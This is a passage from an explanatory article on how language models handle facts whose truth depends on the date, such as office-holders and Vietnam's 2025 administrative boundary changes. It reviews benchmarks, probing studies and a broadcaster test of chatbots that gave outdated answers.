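# Time-indexed truths in language models, and what happens when training labels leave out the date

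## Claims that are true only for a time

A time-indexed claim is one whose truth depends on the date it is about. Claims about who holds an office, where a border runs or what a law requires are usually time-indexed. Language models learn many of them from text written over decades, and developers then train and test the models against stored answers that often have no date.

The US presidency makes a convenient example, because the handovers fall on known days. As dated facts, the recent presidents look like this:

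| Subject | Relation | Object | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | has as president | Barack Obama | 20 January 2009 | 20 January 2017 |
| United States | has as president | Donald Trump | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2021 |
| United States | has as president | Joe Biden | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2025 |
| United States | has as president | Donald Trump | 20 January 2025 | none yet (December 2026) |

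The last two columns give the validity interval, the period during which a fact holds. All four rows are true together as long as the intervals are included. If they are removed, the table lists Obama, Trump and Biden each as the president. The United States has one president at a time, so at most one of those names can be right, and the remaining columns don't identify which. The second and fourth rows also become identical, so the table no longer records the four-year gap between Trump's terms.

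*Presentism, tenselessness and dates* (Orilia, 2024) illustrates changing truth with the claim that Trump is president, which was true, became false "and now is true again". In the version Orilia presented in Siena in February 2024, the claim was "now false" and might become true again. The new wording went online in mid-December 2024, after the election but five weeks before the inauguration, so it was not yet true for a reader that day. An answer that becomes true only later is anachronistic, while one that used to be true but no longer is, is outdated.

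### Four dates behind one question

Suppose someone asks a model "Who is the president of the United States?" on 1 December 2026. The question is in the present tense and names no date, so most people would take its reference date (the date the question is about) to be the date of asking, and the right answer is Trump. On 1 December 2023, the right answer to the same question was Biden.

The two dates can differ when the question contains a date cue, meaning words that fix the reference date. If the question begins with "As of 2023", the right answer is Biden whenever someone asks it. A cue can also be indirect. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on questions that involve time, gives the example "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?" To answer it, one has to work out that the Wall fell in November 1989 before looking up who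 held the office then.

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. If the cutoff is June 2024 and the model is asked who is president, "Biden" is the best answer it could have drawn from its text. A tester has to decide whether to score that answer as of December 2026 or as of June 2024. Choosing June 2024 makes the cutoff the reference date, and "Biden" is then correct.

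The fourth date is the day somebody wrote down the correct answer. An answer key is a set of such answers, and a grader is whatever accepts or rejects a model's replies: a person, an answer key or another model. If a key from March 2024 reads "Joe Biden", a grader that relies on it in December 2026 will reject the true answer and accept the outdated one. A grader that relies on a 2018 key reading "Donald Trump" will accept the true answer, but only by luck, because the key's answer became false in January 2021 and true again in January 2025.

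Both keys consist of undated labels, meaning answers, verdicts or rewards recorded without the date for which they hold. Piryani and colleagues count missing time references among the persistent problems of their field, one that hinders both the people who write the labels and those who score models with them. Most of the datasets in their survey are static snapshots.

### Corrections and updates

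Replacing an old answer is a correction if the answer was never true, and an update if it was true but no longer is.

Computer scientists have drawn a similar distinction for databases. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (in Peter Gärdenfors's collection *Belief Revision*, 1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon use "update" for changes that follow a change in the world, such as a 5% rise in Joe's salary, and "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same. They argue that logicians' standard rules for rational revision need drastic modification before they can describe updates.

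In one example from this literature, Anna knows that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If a friend tells her that the thing on the table is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If he tells her instead that he has just put a book there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may still be there too. In both cases she learns that there is now a book on the table, but she can rule out the magazine only if the world has not changed.

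Suppose two students answer the question about the president in 2023. One writes "Hillary Clinton" and the other writes "Donald Trump". A teacher correctly marks both answers wrong. Clinton was never president, so the first student should drop the claim for every date, while the second should keep the claim and give it an end date, 20 January 2021. The mark "wrong" doesn't show that one answer used to be true, or when it stopped being true. A student who learned only from such marks might reasonably decide never to give either name again. That would be harmless in Clinton's case, but the student would lose the fact that Trump had been president. A similar loss has occurred in experiments that edit a new president into a model.

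Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, distinguishes outdated values from wrong ones. Databases like it supply the questions for many tests of time-dependent knowledge. Under Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, editors mark a value "deprecated" if it contains an error or if people once believed it but it was never correct; the page's example is the geocentric model of the cosmos. Editors give historical values that were correct a start time and an end time, and in a list of a city's mayors they rank the current one "preferred".

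The dates are still easy to lose in a query. Wikidata's short form of query returns only the best-ranked values, without their dates. If no editor has marked a value as preferred, it returns all the values of normal rank, which for an office means past and present holders together, with no dates to tell them apart.

Fact-checkers also have to deal with claims that are true only for a time. Snopes has a rating for items whose original verdict is no longer relevant because of later events, such as the repeal of the law in question. Community Notes, which lets users of X annotate each other's posts, makes finer distinctions. A record in the Birdwatch Archive (2025) has separate fields for factual errors, outdated information, and posts that have become outdated since they were written. Filling in the third field requires knowing the date of the post.

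### Whether a claim without a date is complete

Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence without a date makes a complete claim. Gottlob Frege thought it did not. In his example, the words "this tree is covered with green leaves" express a complete thought only with the time of utterance added, and that thought, if true, is true forever. Cockburn, in *Frege and Prior on Tense and Sense*, imagines finding those words on a piece of paper on a tree. A reader who does not know when somebody wrote them does not know what to make of them. Arthur Prior, who invented tense logic in the 1950s, thought "Socrates is sitting" was complete as it stands, true at some times and false at others. In his logic, operators such as "it has been the case that" turn it into a claim about the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior* (1996), he likened the rival view to a diary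 entry with the date, hour, minute and second beside it.

The best-known argument for Prior's side is David Kaplan's, which Brogaard (2017) lays out in *Time and Tense*. Putting "it has been that" in front of "John is a firefighter" plainly can change its truth value, but it never could if the sentence already had its date built in. Richard (1982), in *Tense, Propositions, and Meanings*, replies that tenses may operate on the meaning of a sentence, roughly the rule that fixes which claim it makes on a given occasion, while the claim itself keeps its date.

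Mark Richard also argues that what we believe has a date built in. He considers this inference: Mary believed that Nixon was president, and she still believes everything she once believed; therefore she believes that Nixon is president. It looks invalid, but it would be valid if what Mary believed had no date in it. Brogaard is not persuaded, because inferences of the same form sound fine (yesterday John dreamed he was president, and now he is dreaming the same thing), and people may reject the one about Nixon only because its conclusion is so outrageous.

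The difference between these views matters little in practice for labels, because the date is needed on both. On Prior's and Kaplan's view, an undated "Biden: correct" from 2024 is a complete verdict that was true and has become false, so a reader needs the date to judge whether it still holds. On Frege's and Richard's view, the label is about 2024 and is still true, but the date is part of its meaning, so a reader needs it to work out what the label claims.

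### How a model comes by an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and developers shape those probabilities in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts missing or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with their gold answers, which makes the model more likely to produce those answers.

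Reinforcement learning with a grader can train a model without showing it a gold answer. The model produces its own answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In retrieval, software looks up documents when someone asks a question and adds them to the model's input, without changing the model's weights.

The date can be lost at several stages. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) points out that pretraining generally ignores when a text appeared. A gold answer may have gone out of date since someone wrote it. If the reward is a single number for right or wrong, a claim that was never true gets the same score as one that is no longer true. Retrieval can supply text from after the training cutoff, but those documents have dates too. Piryani and colleagues give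 the example of a document from 4 August 2015 on Obama's climate policy, in which "today" and "next week" make sense only relative to that day.

Dhingra and colleagues call one result of undated pretraining "averaging". A model that has read both that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers may end up with low confidence in either. In the notation of probability:

P(answer | question) = Σₜ P(t | question) × P(answer | question, t)

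Here t runs over the possible reference dates. The first factor is the weight the model in effect gives each date when the question names none, and the second is the probability of the answer given that date. The numbers below are invented and describe a model with a training cutoff at the end of 2025 answering the undated question about the president.

| Period | Weight of the period | Obama | Trump | Biden |
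|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2017–2020 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2021–2024 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2025 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Weighted sum | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Obama's total is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39, the highest of the three. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore name a president who left office in 2017, even though it puts 90% on the right person for every period. Adding "As of 2025" to the question moves all the weight to the fourth row, and Trump's total becomes 0.90.

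Most of Trump's 0.35 comes from his first term. If 0.05 of the weight moved from the first row to the second, Trump would win by 0.39 to 0.35. The model would then give the correct answer for 2025 largely because of text about 2017 to 2020.

This account is idealised. The sum is an ordinary rule of probability, but a real model is unlikely to contain a table of periods and weights, and its answer can also depend on how the question is worded or how famous the name is.

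Some evidence supports this general picture. Dhingra and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018, one with the year in front of each text and one without. On questions that only the dated version answered correctly, the undated version had often named whoever was more prominent in the training period. The undated version also did worse on facts that held for less than five years than on longer-lasting ones, which we would expect if short-lived answers get little weight. But the dated version scored only slightly higher overall on questions about those years (29.6 against 28.1 out of 100), so averaging cannot have been the main reason these models got things wrong.

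Tests of newer models support the second factor in the formula. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports tests of 18 models on facts with a stated date. On average, the models gave a fact its highest probability when the date lay inside its validity interval, and the five best models separated correct from incorrect statements with win rates of 72% to 83%. Outside the interval, the probability fell gradually. The flat 0.05 in the table is therefore too simple, because an answer that expired recently keeps more of its probability than one that expired long ago.

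## Office-holders: outdated answers about who is pope, president or chief executive

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. About three weeks later, journalists in Finland and the Netherlands asked AI assistants "Who is the Pope?" ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis.

The journalists were taking part in a test by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The testers used the free versions, all of which could search the web. Then 271 journalists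 rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but that figure covers much more than outdated facts. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), such as links that did not support the claim beside them. Sourcing also accounts for most of the gap between Gemini, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants, with 30% to 37%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with little difference between assistants. The accuracy rating covers invented quotations and misreported laws as well as outdated office-holders. The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems, but the journalists did not rate it separately.

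Chatbots also gave outdated answers about office-holders other than the pope. Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, took part in the test and found accuracy problems in 29% of the answers it checked. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that one answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. Another named Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over.

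An assistant that can search the web does not have to rely on what its model learned in training, so the training cutoff alone cannot explain these errors. The EBU found that some assistants had used old documents and others had misreported current ones. Copilot cited a 2014 article and a 2022 video to support an answer about what NATO does. It also wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. In May 2025, Gemini cited a White House page that had the correct information but still treated Trump's re-election as only a possibility.

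In the oddest of these answers, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then added that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing the Dutch Wikipedia article about him. It had found the end of the validity interval but still gave the outdated answer.

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, even though the first round used paid versions of at least three assistants and the second used free ones. All these rates apply to the versions available at the time of testing. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the second test, but on GPT-5 by the time the report came out in October 2025.

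### A newer name that loses to the older one

A model whose training text ended before May 2025 cannot have learned from it that Leo XIV was pope. But many handovers happen well before a model's cutoff. If the model gives an outdated answer about one of these, it may never have learned the newer name, or it may have learned both names and still give the older one a higher probability when the question has no date.

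In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), Hossain, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the two causes using 8,746 successions from Wikidata. Each record names an office-holder, their successor and the date of the handover. Most concern heads of government, head coaches and chairpersons; only 208 concern chief executives and 183 heads of state. The handover had to fall between 2010 and 2024, with a gap or overlap of at most 60 days, and the outgoing holder had to have served at least 180 days. Software applied these rules. The researchers also drew a sample of 200 records for people to check, but had no results from that check when they published.

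They tested four base models, which have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The models are Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen-2.5. All four have weights that anyone can download, date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

Each record yields a plain question and a dated one. For the handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, these would be "Who is the head of state of France?" and, say, "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" The date always falls within the newer holder's term. The model does not have to write anything. Instead, the researchers calculate how strongly it favours each of the two names as a continuation of the prompt:

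s(name | prompt) = (1/n) Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the name)

Tokens are the short pieces a model splits text into, and n is the number of tokens in the name. Dividing by n keeps a long name from ranking lower just because it is long.

A record counts as a parametric temporal conflict ("parametric" because both names are in the model's parameters, or weights) if the order of the two names reverses:

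- s(older name | plain question) > s(newer name | plain question)
- s(newer name | dated question) > s(older name | dated question)

The formal definition requires the newer name to be much more probable in the second line, but for the count it only has to be more probable.

The dated question could also reverse the order when the model barely knows either name. Hossain and colleagues therefore apply a recoverability filter, which keeps a record only if the newer name scores at least −3 on the dated question, an average probability of about 5% per token. This threshold is fairly low because a four-token name can pass with an overall probability of about six in a million, and the later tokens of a name are often easy to guess from the first.

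| Model | Older name ahead on the plain question (all records) | Conflict (all records) | Records that pass the filter | Conflict among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 3.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 6.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 7.3% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

Conflict was most common for heads of state, where it reached 23.5% of Llama's records. In the three larger models, it peaked for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Llama still showed a fair amount of conflict for handovers from 2022 to 2024, which fits its later cutoff.

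This roughly fits the averaging that Dhingra and colleagues describe, because a date cue moves the weight to the newer holder's term. Hossain and colleagues also suspect that older names have an advantage because they appeared more often in the training text, but they did not measure name frequency.

The offices that produce a conflict vary greatly between models. Of the 1,287 records with a conflict in at least one model, only six had a conflict in all four models. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38 despite having the same architecture and training data.

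### How much of the recovery is built in

Putting a date before the plain question, as in "In 2013: Who is the head of state of France?", made the newer name the top answer in 61% to 81% of the conflict cases. Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge "is present, not missing".

But the researchers had already used a date cue to select these cases. They selected them with the wording "As of 2013, who was...?" and measured recovery with "In 2013: Who is...?" If they had used the first wording both times, the recovery rate would have been 100% by construction. The 61% to 81% therefore measures how often an effect found with one wording persists with another. It doesn't measure the share of outdated answers that adding a date would correct.

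In the table, the older name was ahead in 53% to 54% of all records. Adding a date from the newer holder's term reversed the order in 2.4% to 7.3% of all records, which is only about 5% to 14% of the cases where the older name had been ahead. Many of these offices are obscure, and the models may not have known who held them. A model that picked names at random would put the older one ahead half the time, which isn't far from 53%.

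Rewording a question can also change which name is ahead by accident, and the published figures allow a rough check on this. With Llama, the newer name was ahead in 46.0% of records on the plain question and 50.5% on the dated one. Since 7.3% of records switched to the newer name, 2.8% must have switched to the older name, which was wrong for the stated date. For the smallest Qwen model, 2.4% switched to the newer name and 1.9% to the older one. Its conflicts could therefore be largely noise, while Llama clearly switched more often in the right direction.

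Another problem is that the plain question asks who holds the office now, but the "newer" name may also be outdated. Hollande left office in 2017, so the right answer to the question about France is Emmanuel Macron, who is not one of the two candidates in that record. A model that ranks Sarkozy above Hollande has put two outdated answers in the wrong order. A different prompt told the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, which gives it no reason to favour Hollande. This may partly explain why that prompt recovered only 15% to 42% of the conflict cases.

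The second main piece of evidence comes from activation patching, a way of finding out which part of a model's computation affects its answer. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. The model's prediction of the next token comes from the activations of the last token after the final layer. Hossain and colleagues proceeded as follows:

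1. They ran the model on the dated question and saved the last token's activations at one layer.
2. They ran it on the plain question and, at the same layer, replaced the last token's activations with the saved ones.
3. They let the second run finish and checked whether the newer name was now ahead.
4. They repeated this for every layer.

At the most effective layer, the swap put the newer name ahead in 72% to 85% of the conflict cases. It did almost nothing in roughly the first 60% of the layers, which suggests that the date's effect reaches the end of the prompt only late in the computation.

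The height of the peak is less informative, because it is also partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers selected only cases in which the dated run favours the newer name, and copying that run's activations near the end of the computation comes close to copying its answer. With Llama, the most effective layer was the last one, after which little remains except to turn the activations into probabilities.

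A further experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers took the average change that a date makes to the activations and added it to runs of the plain question, which moved 29% to 62% of the conflict cases to the newer name. A random change of the same size moved 18% to 31%. The date-related change moved more cases in all four models, though in Mistral the figures were close, at 29% and 24%. Random changes still moved many cases, which suggests that the two names were often nearly tied to begin with.

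These results compare the scores of two names supplied to the models. When the models wrote their own answers to the question with a date in front, they produced the newer name in only 1% to 15% of the conflict cases tested. The larger Qwen model did so less often with the date (15%) than without it (21%). Base models are poor at answering questions, and one typical output was "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." The low figures may therefore reflect the use of base models more than what the models know, but the 61% to 81% still can't be applied to the answers a user would read.

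The evidence supports the modest claim that some outdated answers come from models that also contain the newer name, especially for prominent offices and in the larger of these models. In most of the records where models favored the older name, including a date did not help.

### Detecting an outdated answer from inside the model

If software could detect a conflict from the plain question alone, it could add a date only where one is needed. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect such conflicts with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They fitted the weights on some offices and tested the probe on others.

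Such a detector is usually measured by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, depending on the model. At the researchers' main threshold, it caught 3% to 23% of the conflicts. These results may be low because many conflicts are near-ties, which leave little for a probe to detect.

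In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training a probe to predict a different target: whether a fact has changed since the model's training cutoff, which they call drift. A fact has drifted if Wikidata lists a different holder on 27 April 2026 than on the cutoff date. They asked six small chat models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024 a set of 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners, each of which specified a year.

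They sorted the answers into five categories. The examples below come from Llama-2, whose cutoff they set at September 2022, and the last column gives each category's total across all six models.

| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | The model's answer | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct | Bank of England, 2014: Carney | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | No | A past holder from the wrong period | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) | 1,903 |
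| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) | 454 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) | 396 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record as a holder | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) | 2,139 |

In this scheme, "anachronism" covers both outdated answers and names that became correct only after the year in the question. Another 12,473 answers, all about facts that didn't change, fall outside the five categories. The researchers used them only to balance the probe's training data.

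The obsolete-current answers are the most excusable because they were still true at the cutoff. The stale-recall answers give an older name even though a more recent one was available before the cutoff.

Handovers after the cutoff explain only a minority of the cases in which the models wrongly named a past office-holder. In 850 cases, the office had changed hands after the cutoff and the models named a former holder. In another 1,903, they named a past holder from the wrong period although nothing had changed since the cutoff, so the right name could have been in their training text. Most wrong answers in the three "changed" categories did not repeat an old name; 2,139 of the 2,989 matched nobody on record. Some of those may be correct names that the matching software missed, or holders whom Wikidata lacks.

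To test the probe, Elbadry and colleagues put all the questions about any one fact in either the training data or the test data, never both. They also used only questions about years after the cutoff. Otherwise the probe could have relied on the year alone, because a question about 2026 is far more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2014. Under these conditions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93.

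Methods that look for signs of uncertainty or error averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 on the same task. There were few such signs to detect, because models often give outdated answers with high confidence. About 31% of the stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, meaning that the model's probabilities were more concentrated.

A much simpler method turned out to be a stronger rival. It ignores the model and asks only how often the office changed hands before the cutoff:

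score = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year. For a club that replaced its coach once a year, the score two years after the cutoff is 1 − exp(−2), or about 0.86. For an office that changed hands every eight years, it is 0.22. This formula reached an AUROC of 0.71, and the probe reached 0.91 on the same questions.

A model's activations cannot contain news from after its training, so the probe must be relying on something that predicts a change. One test gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between their two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the signal is specific to the model.

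That conclusion may be too strong, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. Several US states, including Pennsylvania, got new governors in January 2023. A probe could learn from some of these states that governorships tended to change just after Llama-2's cutoff, and then apply this to the others. But offices changing hands at the same time can't be the whole explanation, because the probe still averaged 0.82 when the researchers extended the data to 18 kinds of fact and tested it on a kind it had not seen in training.

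A second probe is relevant to the difference between corrections and updates. It had to distinguish stale-recall answers, which used to be true, from confabulations, which were never true as far as Wikidata shows. It scored 0.89 to 0.99, so the activations differ between these two kinds of answer, both of which an ordinary grader would mark wrong. The probe may partly be detecting how familiar the model is with the name it has just begun to write. The lowest score is also based on few cases, since that model gave only 18 stale-recall answers.

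The good results for drift are consistent with the poor ones for conflict because the two cases differ. In a conflict, the newer name is in the weights, and a date may bring it out. In drift, the office changed hands after the cutoff, so the current name is usually missing from the weights and the model needs retrieval. The detector therefore works in the cases that call for a search.

Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by looking up the 20% of questions with the highest drift scores for each model and keeping the model's own answers to the rest. This caught 63% of the changed facts, compared with 49% for the formula based on past changes, 45% for a method based on the model's uncertainty about its first token, and 20% for a random choice. In the simulation, every lookup returned the correct name for the year in question. Real searches are less reliable, as Copilot's answer about Francis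 shows.

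## Borders: Vietnam's 2025 merger of provinces

Until 30 June 2025, an office in the old centre of Ho Chi Minh City could have the address Phường Bến Nghé, Quận 1, Thành phố Hồ Chí Minh (Bến Nghé ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City). Since 1 July 2025, the same office has been in Phường Sài Gòn, Thành phố Hồ Chí Minh. The ward has a new name, and District 1 no longer exists.

That day, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces and centrally run cities to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and reduced its 10,035 communes, townships and urban wards ("wards" from here on) to 3,321. VietNamNet reports that the government's plan left only 128 wards unchanged. The reform ended thousands of validity intervals at once, whereas a president leaving office ends one. An official table lists which new units replaced the old ones.

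Even here, the start date is open to argument. Quốc hội's *Nghị quyết về việc sắp xếp đơn vị hành chính cấp tỉnh* (2025), the National Assembly resolution that merged the provinces, took effect on 12 June, but the old provincial governments carried on until the new ones started work on 1 July. Anyone writing an answer key for 20 June would have to decide which date to use.

The reuse of old province names also causes problems. Ủy ban Thường vụ Quốc hội's *Nghị quyết về việc sắp xếp đơn vị hành chính năm 2025* (2025), a resolution of the National Assembly's Standing Committee, required each merged province to take the name of one of its predecessors. The merger eliminated 29 province names, and 23 others now refer to larger territories. Lâm Đồng, for example, was a landlocked highland province until it absorbed Bình Thuận, which gave it a coast. It kept its name, so the answer to "Does Lâm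 Đồng border the sea?" depends on the date.

Old addresses also remain in use. According to Báo Văn Hóa's *Đổi địa giới hành chính* (2026), residents don't have to replace all their documents when a boundary changes. Tuoi Tre News reports that Google Maps keeps older place names as references while it adds new ones. Lao Dong's *Google Maps gradually completes geographical update after merger* reports that some addresses on the map still included the district eight months after the reform. People can therefore keep typing old addresses into chatbots long after they have expired.

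### A benchmark that stores the old answer

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) presents a Vietnamese benchmark of 7,995 questions about the reform. Phan and Nguyen started from the National Statistics Office's conversion table, which lists the old wards that went into each new one. They compared it with a mapping that an open-source project had built from the government's merger portal. The two matched on 10,564 of the office's 10,565 pairs of old and new wards. Phan and Nguyen settled the disagreements by checking the legal resolutions, correcting three ward codes and adding one missing pair. Software then filled fixed question templates from the tables, so no language model wrote the questions or the answers.

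One question is which province Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, belongs to. The right answer is now Ho Chi Minh City. The benchmark also stores the old answer, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, so a grader can tell an outdated reply from one that was never true, such as "Hà Nội". In multiple-choice questions, the old answer is also one of the wrong options.

The answer key is also dated, so "now" in these questions means 1 July 2025. The date has already proved useful, because four of the stored answers became outdated between April and September 2026, when three provinces became centrally run cities and 22 rural communes became urban wards. More changes may follow. Vietnam News' *Public consulted on Hà Nội-Phú Thọ boundary* (2026) describes a plan to move over 4,000 hectares from Phú Thọ to the capital.

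A model could fail these questions because it knows little about Vietnamese wards. To allow for this, Phan and Nguyen sorted the wards into a 2×2 design by whether the province had merged and whether the ward itself had changed. Xã Mù Cả in Lai Châu kept both its name and its province. Xã Ngọc Long kept its name but moved from Hà Giang to Tuyên Quang. In other cases only the ward changed, or both did. Where both changed, the benchmark uses only wards whose province has a new name. Bến Nghé would be a poor test of the province, because "Ho Chi Minh City" is correct both before and after the merger.

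Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform answered 73% to 91% of the questions correctly when nothing had changed. When both the ward and the province had changed, they got 0% to 1% right, and 88% to 95% of their answers matched the old map.

This contrast is less informative than it looks because every question about an unchanged ward names the unit it asks about, so a model can score well by repeating the name. Phan and Nguyen accept that the result shows that models keep an unchanged name, not that they know the unit's geography. The mixed groups also add little evidence, since most of their questions ask for a name that stayed the same. Only 43 old wards kept both their name and their province.

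The unchanged wards are more useful for catching the opposite error, in which a model changes too much. On questions about a ward's province or successor, mentioning the reform lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's score on unchanged wards from 99% to 33%.

Phan and Nguyen also gave models passages to read. The small models got 71% to 98% of answers right when given only a passage from after the reform. When given an old passage and a new one from the same kind of source, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, and adding each passage's date recovered at most four points. Five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers in at most 5% of cases, but they also differed from the small models in size or maker, so knowing about the reform may not fully explain the difference. Software generated most of the new passages from the tables as short texts. Real documents are messier and would probably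 cause more errors.

### Models that know the new map but answer from the old one

In a separate test, Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models short questions about old addresses. Each question had a plain version, a version that began "As of" followed by a month and year after the reform, and a version that began "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units". The main test wards came from provinces whose names no longer existed. Phan and Nguyen counted a model as having learned about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of these wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation.

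Twenty models passed. The true number may be higher, because two others reached the threshold but were not counted since they returned too many empty answers. Of the 26 models that Phan and Nguyen ran themselves instead of through an online service, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

On the plain question, 14 of these 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. The other six ranged from 24% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna to 55% for Muse-Glimmer, whose software inserts today's date before every conversation. Adding a date at the start of the question raised six models to 100%. It had much less effect on others. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 14%.

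This looks like the parametric temporal conflict that Hossain and colleagues found in small base models. But they compared the scores that models gave to two supplied names, whereas here chat models wrote the answers themselves. The effect here is also far larger.

The dated question is better evidence than the one that mentions the reorganisation. Phan and Nguyen used the second question to decide which models had learned about the reform, so those models' high scores on it partly reflect how they were selected. When a question mentions a merger, a model can also guess which neighbour a province joined. MiniMax-M3 did not pass the test, yet its score rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reorganisation. With only a date, its score and those of two similar models stayed between 1% and 8%.

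Counting only answers that name the new province alone is also a strict standard. Claude Fable 5.1 met it for only 2% of wards on the plain question, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province. Usually it named the old province and then added that this had changed, which is arguably the most helpful reply to someone holding an old document. Opus 4.8 scored low with a date for a similar reason. The share of its answers that named only the old province fell from 92% to 10% when the question included a date, but most of its answers then named both. On the plain question, the share of answers that named only the old province ranged from 14% to 100% across the 14 models, and these answers give the user no hint that anything has changed.

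A date can also make a model overcorrect. It led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to place wards in a neighbouring province when those wards had not changed province. Each model's score on those wards fell by roughly 20 points.

A model can name the new province without being able to rewrite an address, which also requires the new ward. Even when the question mentioned the reorganisation, Claude Opus 5.5 named the new ward in 65% of cases, Fable 5.1 in 46% and GPT-6 in 40%. Four other models, including Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer, named the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards but the new ward for at most 4%. Such a model could place Bến Nghé in Ho Chi Minh City but be unable to replace it with Sài Gòn, the new ward.

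### Whether an old address invites an old answer

A more charitable reading of the low scores is that a question mentioning an abolished district might seem to be about the time when the district existed, as a question about the capital of Yugoslavia does. The reference date would then be before July 2025, and the old province would be correct.

Phan and Nguyen tested parts of this idea. They first removed the old province from the question, leaving only the ward and district, so that a model could not copy its answer. On these questions, 19 of the 20 models gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Copying therefore isn't the cause, but the questions still named the abolished district, which could have led the models to answer for the period before the merger.

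They then asked about wards by their new names, without a district. They chose this comparison after seeing earlier results. For 120 names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time and Haiku 5.5 gave it 49% of the time. Nothing in these questions points to the past except that the names are also old ones, so the charitable reading doesn't explain these two models' answers well.

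It works much better for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers about new names, but gave only the old province in 85% to 96% of answers about old addresses without a province. These models seem to take the period from the wording of the address. In another post hoc test, adding the Vietnamese word for "currently" made both models put the new province first at least 92% of the time.

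Some effects of a prefix are unrelated to time, though. When the question included the old province, a filler phrase raised Opus 5.5 from 65% to 92% on the same measure. Filler made little difference on questions without the province.

### Where to put the date

Operators can give a model the date in several places, usually in the system prompt, a text that software places before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. Phan and Nguyen compared these places using 80 old addresses without a province. All the comparisons were post hoc, and most used a single run per model. The table shows how often the models gave only the old province.

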